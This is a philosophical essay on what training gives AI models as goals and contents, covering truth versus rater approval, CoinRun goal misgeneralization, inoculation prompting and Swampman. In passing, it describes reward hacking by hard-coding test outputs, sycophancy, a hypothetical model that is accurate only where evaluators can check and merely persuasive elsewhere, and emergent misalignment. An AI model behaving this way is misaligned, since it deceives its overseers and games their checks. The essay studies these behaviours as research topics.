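Williams thinks the model's training history determines which verdict is right. Pre-training compares the model's prediction with the word that came next in a real text. True continuations are often probable, but when a falsehood is more probable, pre-training favours the falsehood. A model with no other training therefore has the function of producing probable text. When models are trained on ratings, reviewers compare pairs of answers, perhaps for how helpful, honest and harmless they are. Since reviewers mark answers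 down for being false, Williams concludes that this stage can give a model the function of answering truthfully.

The same reasoning applies to checkable tasks, where a disposition persists because its outputs match an answer key or pass a set of tests. If the key still lists Warsaw, "Warsaw" still earns the reward. A program that hard-codes the expected output for each test case earns the same reward as one that does the calculation.

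| Signal | Function it might give the model | "Warsaw" just after the move |
|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction | Producing probable text | Success |
| Human ratings | Giving true answers | Failure |
| Human ratings | Giving answers that raters approve | Success, if the raters have not heard the news |
| Checkable answers | Giving true answers | Failure |
| Checkable answers | Matching the key | Success, until someone corrects the key |

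The function of the whole model does not determine what its parts represent. To continue a text by someone who is bad at geography, a pre-trained model might first compute a country's true capital and then give a different answer, or it might rely only on which words tend to occur together. Williams suggests testing this where geography and word statistics diverge. For example, "Australia" may well occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra". Researchers could alter the model's activations to fit either geography or word statistics more closely and see which change improves its performance more.

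Williams describes a 2023 experiment by Chen and colleagues that does part of this. They trained probes to read a city's latitude and longitude from the activations of two language models. Then they pushed the activations towards or away from the values that the probes associated with the city's real position. Pushing them away made the models much worse at naming the city's country, and pushing them closer helped only a little. Williams points out that both models had only been through pre-training, so by his standard the researchers should have measured how probable the answers were rather than whether they were true. They also did not test word statistics as a rival explanation.

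### Reference through text

All this assumes that the states of a text-only model can be about Poland. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2026) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that they can. They set two conditions for what they call referential grounding, the connection between a representation and the thing it represents. The system's states must stand in appropriate causal and informational relations to the world, and a history of selection must have given them the function of carrying this information.

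The people who wrote the training text lived in the world, so their text carries information about it. In a post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière add that people also depend on long causal chains when they learn about quarks or ancient cities from books and instruments. They concede that a model depends entirely on such chains, which makes it substantially different from an animal.

For the second condition, they appeal mainly to fine-tuning, the further training that follows pre-training. If developers train a model for factual accuracy, its success depends on what is true, so the states that help it answer truthfully persist because they carry information about the world. More tentatively, they argue that text prediction alone may be enough in tightly constrained domains such as board games, where keeping track of the board helps predict the next move. A camera or robot body would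 matter only if training selected internal states for guiding action through it, as may happen in recent models that learn from images, language and movements together.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, accepts that training is a form of selection but denies that it connects a model's states to the world. A frog whose prey detector misfires goes hungry, so the world its states are about also selects them. Raters judge text, and the model receives only a number. Cojocariu concludes that the model's selection history gets its connection to the world from the raters. He compares the model to an AI-generated picture of a cat, which looks right although no cat was photographed. But the comparison leaves out a causal chain that he grants elsewhere is real, running from fires, through what people write about fire, to the model's parameters.

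Cojocariu also imagines settlers who take a language model from Earth to Mars. They soon use "heavy" and "outside" differently, because gravity is weaker and going outside without protection is lethal. The model keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on text the settlers wrote. Cojocariu infers that the model's states follow text about a world rather than the world itself.

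This does not seem to follow. A frog in a laboratory also keeps snapping at pellets, and most teleosemanticists count that as misrepresentation, which requires content. A state that gets its content from its history should be slow to adjust when the surroundings change. Cojocariu's argument about the raters is stronger. The frog's states persisted because they helped feed the frog, whereas a chatbot's states may have persisted because they satisfied raters, and this difference matters even if text can connect a model to the world.

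### Truth and approval

The truth of an answer affects the model only indirectly. Raters have limited time and knowledge, and the score comes from a reward model that predicts their judgements. A false answer can earn a high score if the rater is fooled or the reward model predicts badly.

Suppose that a model has two ways of answering hard questions. The careful method gives the right answer 80% of the time, and raters approve 90% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. The polished method is right only 60% of the time but sounds more convincing, so raters approve 95% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. The rates of approval are then

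careful: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76

polished: 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.85

If each approval earns one point, training will shift the model towards the polished method. If raters had approved every right answer and no wrong ones, the careful method would have earned an average of 0.8 points per answer and the polished method 0.6.

Truth still makes a difference in this example, because raters approve right answers more often than wrong ones whichever method the model uses. In Sober's terms, truth doesn't merely accompany success, as a heart's thumping accompanies its pumping. Williams is therefore right that truth can help cause a disposition to persist, but it does so only by raising approval. When an answer has one without the other, the reward depends on approval. A convincing falsehood earns the full reward in training, whereas a pellet never fed a frog, so convincing falsehoods are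 among the successes that explain why the disposition persisted. If a desire is for the effect that explains why it persisted, as Papineau holds, then a goal state that persisted because of both true answers and convincing falsehoods seems to be for approval.

Even so, "approval" may be too general a description, just as "reducing the loss" was for the functions of circuits. We should ask how a particular state raised the score. One state may have done so by making the model check its arithmetic on questions where raters could spot mistakes, so its function is to get the arithmetic right. Another may have made answers agree with the user's stated opinion, a tendency known as sycophancy. Both states could exist in the same model, and then there would be no single answer to whether ratings had selected for truth or for approval.

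A third kind of state would aim at approval in the strict sense. Suppose a model keeps track of what its evaluator is likely to believe and plans its answers accordingly, making them accurate where the evaluator can check and merely persuasive elsewhere. Both kinds of answer then serve the same outcome, approval. Researchers could distinguish this state from one that aims at truth only by looking at questions the evaluator predictably gets wrong.

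Coelho Mollo and Millière also raise the possibility that the contents of a model's states do not match human concepts. A reward model might give high scores to some combination of length, tone and vocabulary that has no name. If a goal state persisted because it produced this combination, its content would be hard to describe in ordinary words, even if that content were fully determinate.

Checkable tasks don't rely on fallible raters, but mistakes in the tests can have the same effect as mistakes by raters. How much this matters depends on the task. It is hard to get the right answer to a difficult sum without calculating correctly, but a few tests can easily miss a fault in a long program. Even if the training signal is always correct, training may still produce a proxy goal.

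### Having a function and having a goal

Something can have a function without having a goal, as a heart does. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) argues that a system has goals only if it has a kind of history that reinforcement learning can provide but supervised learning cannot.

Butlin starts from Dretske's account of action, which, like Dretske's theory of content, relies on recruitment by learning. An output is an action if it is caused by an internal state that learning recruited because of what that state indicates. When a bird has learned to eat red pellets, its eating them meets this condition. So do the outputs of AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts pictures into 1000 categories. Some pattern of activity in AlexNet is correlated with pictures of pandas, and training made this pattern cause the answer "panda" because of that correlation. He thinks this makes Dretske's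 account too broad, since AlexNet classifies pictures without pursuing anything.

He contrasts it with DQN, a system from 2015 that learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen and the score. Nobody gives DQN the correct move, and each move affects what appears on the screen next. A move that earns no points may be the only way to reach a position where points are available. DQN therefore estimates Q(s, a), the total reward it can expect after taking action a in situation s. After each move it adjusts the estimate in the direction of

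R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward it has just received, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the best action available there, and γ is a number that gives later rewards less weight.

Suppose opening a door earns nothing, walking through it earns 10 points and ends the game, and γ is 0.9. All estimates start at zero, and for simplicity each adjustment corrects the whole difference. In the first game, the estimate for walking through the door rises to 10, but the estimate for opening it stays at zero. In the second game, the estimate for opening it rises to 0.9 × 10 = 9. From then on, the system can choose to open the door because doing so lets it walk through and earn the 10 points.

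Butlin calls this "sensitivity to instrumental value", and on his instrumental view it is what makes something an agent. An agent must, at least sometimes, respond differently to different inputs because of what it has learned. Information about how its outputs affect later inputs must influence the process that produced these responses, and that process must function to promote a specific kind of feedback over whole episodes of interaction. Butlin also intends this as an account of having a goal. DQN meets these conditions, but AlexNet doesn't, because its answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next.

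The view also excludes systems that learn only which of several options yields the most reward, if their choices don't change the situation. The two-option policy that learned to prefer A is one such system, so on this view it has no goal, though its tendency to choose A may have a function. A robot that follows a programmed route through a maze is not an agent either, because it has learned nothing. Neither is a network trained by supervised learning to copy an agent's moves. But DQN remains an agent after its developers stop training it, because its moves still result from the right kind of learning.

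Butlin attributes goals to whole systems, and he says he is not describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. DQN can have a goal in this sense without an inner state that represents the goal. R-Max, another algorithm he discusses, has something closer to a goal state. It keeps one table of where each action leads and another of how rewarding each situation is, then looks several steps ahead and chooses the most rewarding sequence of actions. If someone changed the table of rewards, the same planning procedure would pursue a different outcome. So we can use the instrumental view to establish that a system has goals, but we have to look inside the system to find out whether it has a goal state, and we need a theory of content to find out what that state is about.

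### Language models and language agents

In 2022 Butlin concluded that language models trained only to predict text are not agents. During pre-training, the model's prediction has no effect on which text it sees next. When someone later uses the model to write, each word it produces becomes part of its next input, so planning ahead would be useful. But pre-training did not favour words for their later effects. Some translation programs compare several complete sentences before choosing one, but Butlin does not count this as agency because the programs do not choose a sentence for its effect on later inputs.

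He granted that prediction could be one ingredient of agency. A chatbot that could predict a user's reply to each possible message, and evaluate the conversations that might follow, could choose its messages for their consequences.

Butlin returned to the question in a later paper on language agents. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, it is not obvious that these systems are agents, since they choose what to do by querying a language model. According to the lecture slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, he now considers a chatbot without fine-tuning a borderline case, because it may be able to learn during a conversation from the text so far. If this learning is systematic enough, it could make the model's outputs sensitive to instrumental value even though no parameter changes.

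Chatbots trained on human ratings qualify because training rewards a whole answer, so it can favour early words for the later words they lead to. The reservation is that training rewards the response to each prompt separately, so it does not favour saying something now for its effect later in the conversation. The agents in the simulated town qualify because they store memories, reflect periodically and keep explicit lists of goals. The clearest case is Reflexion, a type of language agent that evaluates its own attempts and uses the results in later ones.

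Reinforcement learning on long tasks can extend selection beyond the single answers on which chatbots are rated. A coding agent may run a program, read the error message, edit a file and try again, and receive a reward only if the final version passes its tests. Training then favours early steps because they contribute to success many steps later. On Butlin's criterion, this stage seems the most likely to give a language model goals that extend beyond a single answer.

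According to the slides, Butlin thinks existing language agents probably do not have desires, even though they represent goals. He uses an example from the philosopher Warren Quinn about a man who is disposed to turn on radios but sees nothing good in doing so. Butlin thinks a desire must play a part in practical reasoning and must come from processes that tend to make an agent's desires coherent, as when frustration leads someone to revise them. The agents in the simulated town fail the second condition because their designers wrote down their goals.

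The radio example supports a distinction between goals and desires, but it does not suggest that the man's state lacks content, since the state is plainly directed at radios being on. Butlin's first condition matters more for the content of goals. It depends on whether the language model has acquired the function of responding to a stated goal with outputs that promote it, in addition to the function of predicting words. The slides treat this as an open empirical question.

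If training has given a model the general function of promoting whatever outcome its instructions describe, a new goal could get its content in the way that a new pattern on Millikan's chameleon gets its function. Such a model could form a state with the derived function of bringing about a Valentine's Day party, although no party occurred in training. The derived function depends on what the general function is. If raters had approved of plans that merely looked likely to succeed, the derived function might be to produce a convincing plan for a party.

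### When the stages conflict

A state may persist through several stages of training that favour it for different reasons. Selection likewise favoured the penguin's forelimb first for flight and later for swimming. In the 1990s Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith developed a "modern history" view of functions, on which a trait's function is the effect that explains why selection has maintained it in the recent past, so the flipper's function is swimming.

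This view gives later stages priority over pre-training. Suppose pre-training produced a circuit that names capital cities because this helped predict text, and fine-tuning preserved the circuit because it made answers true. The circuit's function is now to give true answers, so if Poland moved its capital, the answer "Warsaw" would become a failure.

Some circuits may play no part in later training, such as those for a rare language that appeared only in pre-training. The modern history view implies that a circuit no longer has a function if selection has not maintained it recently. This is reasonable for the remains of eyes in blind cave fish, which degenerated once selection stopped preserving them. But unused parameters can stay exactly as they were, and the model may still handle the language well. For networks, it seems better to say that a state keeps its function until later training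 gives it a new one or removes it.

Different pressures can also act at the same time. In later stages, developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its earlier probabilities. If r is the reward for an answer, the quantity that training then increases is the average of

r − β log(p_new / p_old)

where p_old and p_new are the earlier and current probabilities of that answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training reaches the best possible balance, p_new is proportional to p_old × e^(r/β).

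For example, suppose the earlier model names Sydney as the capital of Australia 60% of the time and Canberra 40% of the time. Raters give 1 point for Canberra and none for Sydney. With β = 1, the probability of "Canberra" rises to about 64%, and with β = 0.5 it rises to about 83%. The remaining tendency to say "Sydney" comes from pre-training, but the penalty is still helping to preserve it. Recent selection has favoured both true answers and closeness to the earlier model, so the modern history view gives neither priority.

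Looking at smaller parts of the model can sometimes resolve such a conflict. One circuit may persist because it links words that often occur together, and another because it leads to true answers. But if a single state contributed to both results, it may have both functions, and its content may be indeterminate in the way Bergman describes for the frog.

The modern history view also leaves open how recent the relevant selection must be. If developers finish with a short round of training that teaches a model to refuse certain requests, that round gives new functions only to the states it maintained for new reasons, so the model's other states do not become about refusals. But a goal state that guides everything the model does might play a part in every round. Suppose that ratings first favoured such a state because it led to answers that people approved, and that training on code then favoured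 it because it led to programs that passed tests. The state is for passing tests if only the last stage counts, but if both count, it may be for satisfying whoever or whatever evaluates the output. Whether training had replaced the model's goal or preserved it would then depend on the choice of period.

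## Goal misgeneralization compared with the frog

Even a single stage of training with a correct reward can leave it unclear what a goal state was selected for. The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and runs and jumps to the right, avoiding monsters and obstacles, to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million time steps. The agent saw only the pixels on the screen. The only reward was 10 points for touching the coin, which also ended the level. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

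The agent learned to reach the coin reliably. When the researchers then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place, it still dodged the monsters and got to the right-hand end, but it generally ignored the coin.

The agent could have been heading for the wall rather than moving right, so the researchers made the wall passable. The agent reached it 114 times and walked through it every time. The researchers also trained agents on mixtures of levels, and when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents went for the coin far more often.

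### A definition based on behaviour

The trainers in CoinRun rewarded exactly what they wanted, so a flawed reward signal did not cause the misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes the feedback in such cases as underspecified, meaning that it is correct but fits more than one goal.

In their terms, a model is capable of a task if a little tuning would make it do the task well. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it does the corresponding task well without further tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model in a new setting has the capabilities needed for the intended goal, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal. This excludes mere incompetence, so they do not count the case where one of their agents got stuck after they turned its view upside down.

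The same agent is a clear positive case. Its task was to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it could copy a partner that knew the order. When the researchers substituted a partner that always chose a wrong order, the agent kept following it and was penalized repeatedly. Its input included its past rewards, so it had enough information to detect that something was wrong.

Shah and colleagues say that their definition does not require a model to represent a goal or desire it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) says the CoinRun agent learned the goal "go to the end of the level". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the experiment to show how a model can draw the wrong general lesson from its training data. Both descriptions fit the agent's behaviour. If teleosemantics is true, however, behaviour in new levels does not settle what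 a goal state is about, and the agent might have wanted the coin all along.

### Coins, flies and red flowers

The coin corresponds to the frog's fly, because the agent was rewarded for reaching it. The end of the level corresponds to the small dark moving thing, and a level's end without a coin corresponds to the pellet.

To compare the theories, we can suppose that the agent has a goal state, G, that keeps it heading right, though it may not have one. The network had no memory and chose each move from a single picture, so it would have to produce G again at every step. The agent may have had only habits, such as jumping at ledges and otherwise pressing right. It could still have a goal in Butlin's sense, since training rewarded its moves for their later effects, but there would be no goal state whose content needed explaining.

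The kimu, who climb hills to reach red things and so escape the snorf, are a closer match to goal misgeneralization than the frog is. The dispute about the kimu is over what they want, while the dispute about the frog is mostly over what it detects. Also, a fly is itself small and dark, whereas the coin and the end of the level are separate things that were always in the same place, as were red things and safety from the snorf. Moving the coin is like planting a red flag among the snorf, because both separate the thing pursued from the benefit of reaching it.

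Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues is closer to the frog case. They rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. In training, a single object had both the colour and the shape. On a view like Agar's, which combines the properties that mattered in the past, the agent's goal might be to reach a *yellow line*, and neither object in the test would satisfy it.

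### What each theory implies about the coin

The verdicts in this table are inferences from each theory's rule.

| Theory | What G is about | Has the agent failed if it reaches an end without a coin? |
|---|---|---|
| Papineau | Getting the coin | Yes |
| Millikan | Getting the coin | Yes |
| Shea | Probably getting the coin | Probably |
| Dretske | Unsettled between the coin and the end of the level | Not clearly |
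| Neander, extended to goals | Moving right or reaching the end | No |
| Pober | Reaching the end wall | No |

On Papineau's theory, the content of a goal state is the effect that explains why the state persisted. Running to the end of a level earned a reward only because it brought the agent to a coin. So the content of G is getting the coin, and an agent that runs past one has failed to get what it wants. Millikan's theory gives the same result, because the presence of a coin at the end was a Normal condition for the agent's success. Shea's theory probably does too, because getting the coin was the outcome that learning stabilised.

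Sober's distinction excludes the wall, because touching it contributed nothing to the reward. It does not exclude moving right, which was how the agent reached the coin. Papineau's idea of a specific function doesn't clearly help, since no other part of the agent has the job of ensuring there is a coin at the end. But by his chocolate criterion, a desire is for what the agent pursues for its own sake. G is then for moving right, since the agent keeps going past a visible coin and even past the end wall. Papineau's two ways of identifying a desire's object therefore seem to conflict here.

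The chain can also be extended beyond the coin, because touching the coin always produced the reward. G might then be for getting reward, just as the frog's state R might be about whatever increases fitness. The agent that followed its partner to the wrong spheres is some evidence against this, because it had information about its rewards and did not act on it. A theorist who relies only on selection could reply that this agent also wanted reward and made an error, but that reply would apply to almost any behaviour.

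Dretske's theory does not settle whether the agent's goal is the coin or the end of the level, because during training any state that indicated the way to the end of the level also indicated the way to the coin. The agent learned everything it does, so learning alone has not settled the content of its goal. But Dretske's argument concerned animals that can keep learning new signs, whereas the CoinRun network stopped learning when its training ended.

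According to Pober's theory, to desire something is to have a reward system that predicts it will be rewarding. The theory applies to a part of the network called the critic. Another part, the actor, chooses the moves. The critic estimates how much reward is still to come, and training uses this estimate to judge whether a move turned out better than expected. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. They were highest just before the agent passed through the wall.

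It seems better not to count the critic's estimates as desires, because the critic plays no part in choosing moves once training is over. An animal's predictions of reward, by contrast, help to cause its actions. If the critic's estimates were desires, the agent would have wanted to be at the wall even though it walked straight through it.

Bergman's view allows G to have both contents. *Getting the coin* explains why training preserved G, and *reaching the end* better predicts what the agent will do in a new level. This describes the case accurately, but it means there is no single answer to whether the agent got what it wanted.

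### Whether the network registered the coin

If Neander's theory is extended from perception to goals, it implies that G can be about coins only if something in the network responded to coins. If nothing did, the agent never wanted the coin, because it had no concept of a coin.

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a CoinRun agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. The researchers paired the agent with an expert that could get the coin wherever it was. They then trained a helper program, on levels where the coin had been moved, to choose at each step which of the two should act. One version of the helper received the game's image. It called in the expert 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when there was none. Another version received only the activity in the agent's second-to-last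 layer. It called in the expert 6.1% of the time with a coin present and 13.4% of the time without one, mostly near ledges.

This evidence is indirect. The researchers trained the helper to earn rewards, so it might have relied on ledges because they were a good enough cue, even if the layer also contained information about coins. An earlier layer might also have contained that information. A probe trained to detect coins would be a better test.

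Other results suggest the agent was at most slightly sensitive to the coin. When Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment, their agent earned nearly the same reward whether the moved coin was visible or invisible. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin a little less often than a policy that could not see it would have. In *CoinRun* (2023), another trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the trained agent may have done better only because it avoided hazards better.

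If the network did not respond to the coin, the extended version of Neander's theory clearly implies that the agent was not aiming at coins. But Millikan would not accept that an agent must respond to what it aims at. She could say that an agent can aim at coins by following a cue that used to lead to them, as her tortoise does with food. More evidence about the network would not settle this disagreement.

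### Where the comparison with the frog fails

CoinRun's program specifies that touching the coin earns 10 points and that nothing else earns any, whereas nobody wrote down what frogs' visual systems were selected for. So we do not need to ask whether the agent was selected for finding coins or *uninfected* coins, as we do with the frog and its food. But the reward rule does not specify what any inner state of the network is for.

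Artiga claims that frogs would have evolved to detect red triangles if flies had looked like red triangles. This is a thought experiment, but researchers can test the corresponding claim about CoinRun by moving the coin and training again. When Shah and colleagues placed coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level during training, the resulting agent went for coins wherever they were. This confirms that the reward depended on the coin and that a network could learn to look for it. But the new run produced a different agent, so it is not direct evidence of the first agent's goal.

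Finally, researchers can inspect a network much more completely than a frog. They can record all its activity, replay the same situation and remove only the coin from the image. In principle, they could know everything about the agent's training and inner workings. The theories of content would still imply different goals for the agent, which suggests that the dispute about the frog is not mainly due to ignorance of its history.

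### How often the two goals must come apart

Since 2% of levels made such a difference in CoinRun, it is worth calculating how strongly rare levels can favour one goal over another. Suppose that the agent follows a coin-seeking policy with probability p and an end-seeking policy otherwise. In a share α of the levels, the coin is not at the end, and the end-seeking policy earns nothing. In all other levels both policies earn 1 point. On average, the coin-seeking policy earns 1 and the end-seeking policy earns 1 − α, so the difference is α. Using the replicator equation, we get

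dp/dt = p(1−p)α

The log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), rise at the constant rate α, from about −4.6 when p is 1% to about 4.6 when p is 99%. This rise therefore takes about 9.2/α in the equation's units of time, which are not steps in the game. With the ordinary gradient's extra factor of p(1−p), the same rise takes about 216/α.

| Share of levels that separate the goals | Time under the replicator equation | Time under the ordinary gradient |
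|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92 | 2,160 |
| 2% | 460 | 10,800 |
| 1% | 920 | 21,600 |
| 0.1% | 9,200 | 216,000 |
| 0% | Never | Never |

In practice the disadvantage would be smaller, because an end-seeking agent sometimes hits the coin by accident. If it gets the moved coin 59% of the time and a coin-seeking agent always gets it, the difference is 0.41α, and the rise takes about 22/α under the replicator equation.

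The model is crude, since a real network does not switch between two complete policies and may have to learn to recognise coins from scratch. But it shows why a correct reward may not be enough. A run of T units of time can take the coin-seeking policy from 1% to 99% only if α is at least 9.2/T.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a related result without assuming anything about how the network changes. They scale total rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and suppose that training stops at some policy whose average reward is within ε of the best possible. A policy that pursues the proxy goal loses reward in only a share α of the training levels, and at most 1 point in each, so its average shortfall is at most α. If α is at most ε, training may therefore stop at that policy, even if the policy does badly in later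 levels.

The experiments tested this with a simulated mouse in three kinds of maze. In one, the mouse was rewarded for reaching cheese that was usually in the top left corner. In another, the cheese was usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse had to collect keys to open chests, and only the chests earned a reward. Training on a fixed mixture of levels produced goal misgeneralization in the corner and key mazes until about 10% of the levels separated the two goals. In the dish maze, about 1% was enough to prevent it.

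These thresholds differ from each other and from the 2% that sufficed in CoinRun, so α is not the only factor. The difficulty of learning each goal probably matters too. Training for much longer made the mouse only slightly more robust in the dish maze, whereas the equation implies that the threshold falls in proportion to the length of training.

The researchers also tried minimax-regret training. An agent's *regret* in a level is the difference between the best achievable reward and the reward it gets, and the training aims to make the agent's worst regret as small as possible. In practice, a second program, the adversary, searches for levels with high regret and trains the agent on those. If the mouse ignores the cheese, levels with the cheese away from the corner produce high regret, so the adversary selects them more often. This effectively increases α during training. All the versions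 they tested succeeded in the corner maze when only 1% of the original levels separated the goals.

In theory, a policy that comes within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best average reward on any mixture of the available levels. Real adversaries are less reliable. In the key maze, one version did worse than ordinary training because it estimated the best achievable reward in a level from the agent's highest past reward there. The agent rarely did well by chance in the levels with few chests, so the adversary underestimated the agent's regret in them.

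### When training never separates the goals

At α = 0, dp/dt is zero for every p, so nothing favours either policy. An adversary that can only replay levels from the training set cannot help, because the set contains no levels that separate the goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that an adversary that edits levels can still succeed if its edits can produce such levels.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a general lemma about this situation in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the two goals make exactly the same policies optimal under every condition available in training. Suppose an environment is ambiguous in this way, and under some other condition every policy that is best for the second goal is very bad for the first. If the training method might produce any agent that performs optimally in training,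 it may produce one that pursues the second goal under new conditions.

The lemma leaves open which agent will result, and real training methods are more likely to produce some agents than others that perform equally well. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour proxies that are simpler to learn than the intended goal or that provide more frequent feedback. Moving right is plausibly simpler to learn than reaching the coin, since an agent can do it without recognising coins.

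Training can leave it ambiguous whether a model's goal is truth or approval, even if the evaluator makes no mistakes. In an example from Friedl and colleagues, an engineer correctly checks a model's labels for computer code, and the model might learn to give either the correct label or the label the engineer would give.

Selection may still have a determinate target at α = 0. The coin caused every reward, and the wall caused none. Policies that reached the end lasted, and policies that got stuck on the way did not, because reaching the end led to a coin. On Garson's definition, that is enough for the surviving policy to have the function of getting coins. But selection did not favour agents that look for coins over agents that run to the end.

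The third premise, that selection has a determinate target, is therefore true in one sense and false in another. There is a fact about which outcome earned the reward, but training may not have selected between inner states that would pursue different outcomes in other environments. Millikan and Papineau can base content on the fact about reward alone, but then an agent may "want" something it has never been disposed to look for.

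As α grows and training produces agents that do look for coins, the theories begin to give the same answer. The coin then explains the reward, the network responds to the coin, and the agent pursues it. The theories differ on agents that succeeded in training without responding to the coin.

### Same answers, different prompts

The theories that favour the coin all appeal to what training rewarded. Inoculation prompting creates a difficulty for them because it changes what a model learns without changing the rewarded answers. Developers add an instruction to the training prompts asking for the behaviour they don't want, then remove it when they use the model.

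Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model on maths answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. Without any instruction, the model learned both habits. When every training prompt began with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered in English once the instruction was removed, though it still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the trained model answered in Spanish but almost never used capitals.

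An experiment by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, is closer to CoinRun. They trained a model to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4 by how positive they were. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always scored 3 or 4 and all others scored 2 or less, so mentioning ambiance was a proxy for being positive. They tested the model on reviews with the reverse pattern. After ordinary training, the model relied on the proxy and did badly. It did much better if the training prompts had told it to give higher scores to reviews that mentioned ambiance, and the best instruction recovered most of the lost accuracy. Instructions about an irrelevant concept, such as shoe size, worked much less well.

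Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising, so training does less to change the model in general. The supervised update for a two-option policy, η(1−p), shows how this could work. If the model would answer in Spanish with probability 0.01, the first update is 0.99η. If the instruction raises that probability to 0.99, the update is only 0.01η, even though the correct answer is the same. Small updates can still add up, which might explain why longer training sometimes weakens the effect, as Anthropic reports on its Alignment Science Blog.

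This explanation is probably incomplete. Wichers and colleagues generally found that instructions worked better if they strongly elicited the behaviour before training. But in one experiment, on code written to pass only the visible test, the instructions worked even though none of them made the model cheat before training. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) also reports that such instructions often fail to elicit harmful behaviour before training, perhaps because the model refuses harmful requests.

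Both groups used supervised training, so their experiments do not directly show what happens when a model learns from rewards. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* extends the idea with a method that generates answers from prompts that discourage bad behaviour, then trains the model as if those answers were responses to prompts that permit it. This kept models from learning to write special-case code for faulty tests and from becoming sycophantic, even though the training signal still mistakenly favoured both.

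If content depends only on which answers training favoured, then the two models trained on restaurant reviews have states with the same content, because they learned from the same reviews and scores. On this view, one model just makes fewer mistakes. The view is possible, but it misses what seems to be the most important difference between the models, which is that one relies on ambiance and the other mostly does not.

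A teleosemanticist can improve the account by including the circumstances in which a state succeeded. In the inoculated model, a circuit that raised the score for ambiance helped the model follow its instructions. Following such an instruction could therefore be the circuit's function, and the instruction could be a Normal condition for performing it. The instruction must have made a difference, because the irrelevant one about shoe size was also always present. The poor results with irrelevant instructions suggest that it did. The history that determines content therefore has to include how the model produced its answers, as well as which answers training favoured.

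Even then, it may be unclear which circumstances count. Tan and colleagues inoculated a model against *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many other ways. The inoculated model mostly behaved well, but the instruction "You write secure code" could still bring the bad behaviour back. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) also found that prompts resembling the training instruction could trigger bad behaviour in several inoculated models, even if the prompts had the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker but still present when the models had learned from their own answers.

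These models seem to have learned to respond partly to an instruction's form rather than its meaning. The two always occurred together in training, as the coin and the end of the level did in CoinRun.

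## Identical networks with different histories

An inoculated model uncontroversially differs from an ordinary one, because inoculation changes a model's parameters. Historical theories of content imply that even two networks with exactly the same parameters can have different goals.

Such a pair should be easy to make. Suppose a second version of CoinRun gives its 10 points and ends the level when the agent reaches the last square before the end wall, whether or not a coin is there. In training the coin is always on that square, so the two versions give the same rewards at the same moments. If both runs start from the same parameters and use the same random numbers, their first updates are identical. The agents then make the same moves, see the same pictures and earn the same rewards, so every later update is identical too.

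The two trained networks have identical weights and would behave the same way in any level. But the coin caused the rewards in one training run, and the agent's position caused them in the other. If the networks have goal states, Papineau's theory implies that one network's goal is to get coins and the other's is to reach the end of the level.

### Swampman and the accidental rabbits

Philosophers have argued about accidental creatures since at least 1976, when Christopher Boorse imagined a population of rabbits that came together by chance. Boorse thought the rabbits' parts would still have functions, and offered the case as a counterexample to Wright's historical analysis of functions.

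The best-known case is Donald Davidson's, from 1987. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. It destroys his body and, by pure coincidence, turns the tree into his exact physical replica. This Swampman moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy, and none of Davidson's friends notices anything wrong. Davidson used the story to argue that physically identical people might mean different things by the same words, not to object to historical theories. He concluded that Swampman means nothing by his words, because the replica has never learned what they refer to.

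Millikan had described a similar accidental double in 1984 and also denied that it had any beliefs or hopes. In *On Swampkinds* (Millikan 1996), she explains that Davidson was concerned with the replica's lack of personal experience, whereas she was more concerned with its lack of evolutionary history.

Critics of teleosemantics turned the story into an argument against the theory:

1. If teleosemantics is true, a creature has beliefs and desires only if selection shaped the mechanisms behind them.
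2. Selection has shaped nothing in Swampman.
3. So if teleosemantics is true, Swampman has no beliefs or desires.
4. Swampman does have beliefs and desires, since he is physically just like Davidson.
5. So teleosemantics is false.

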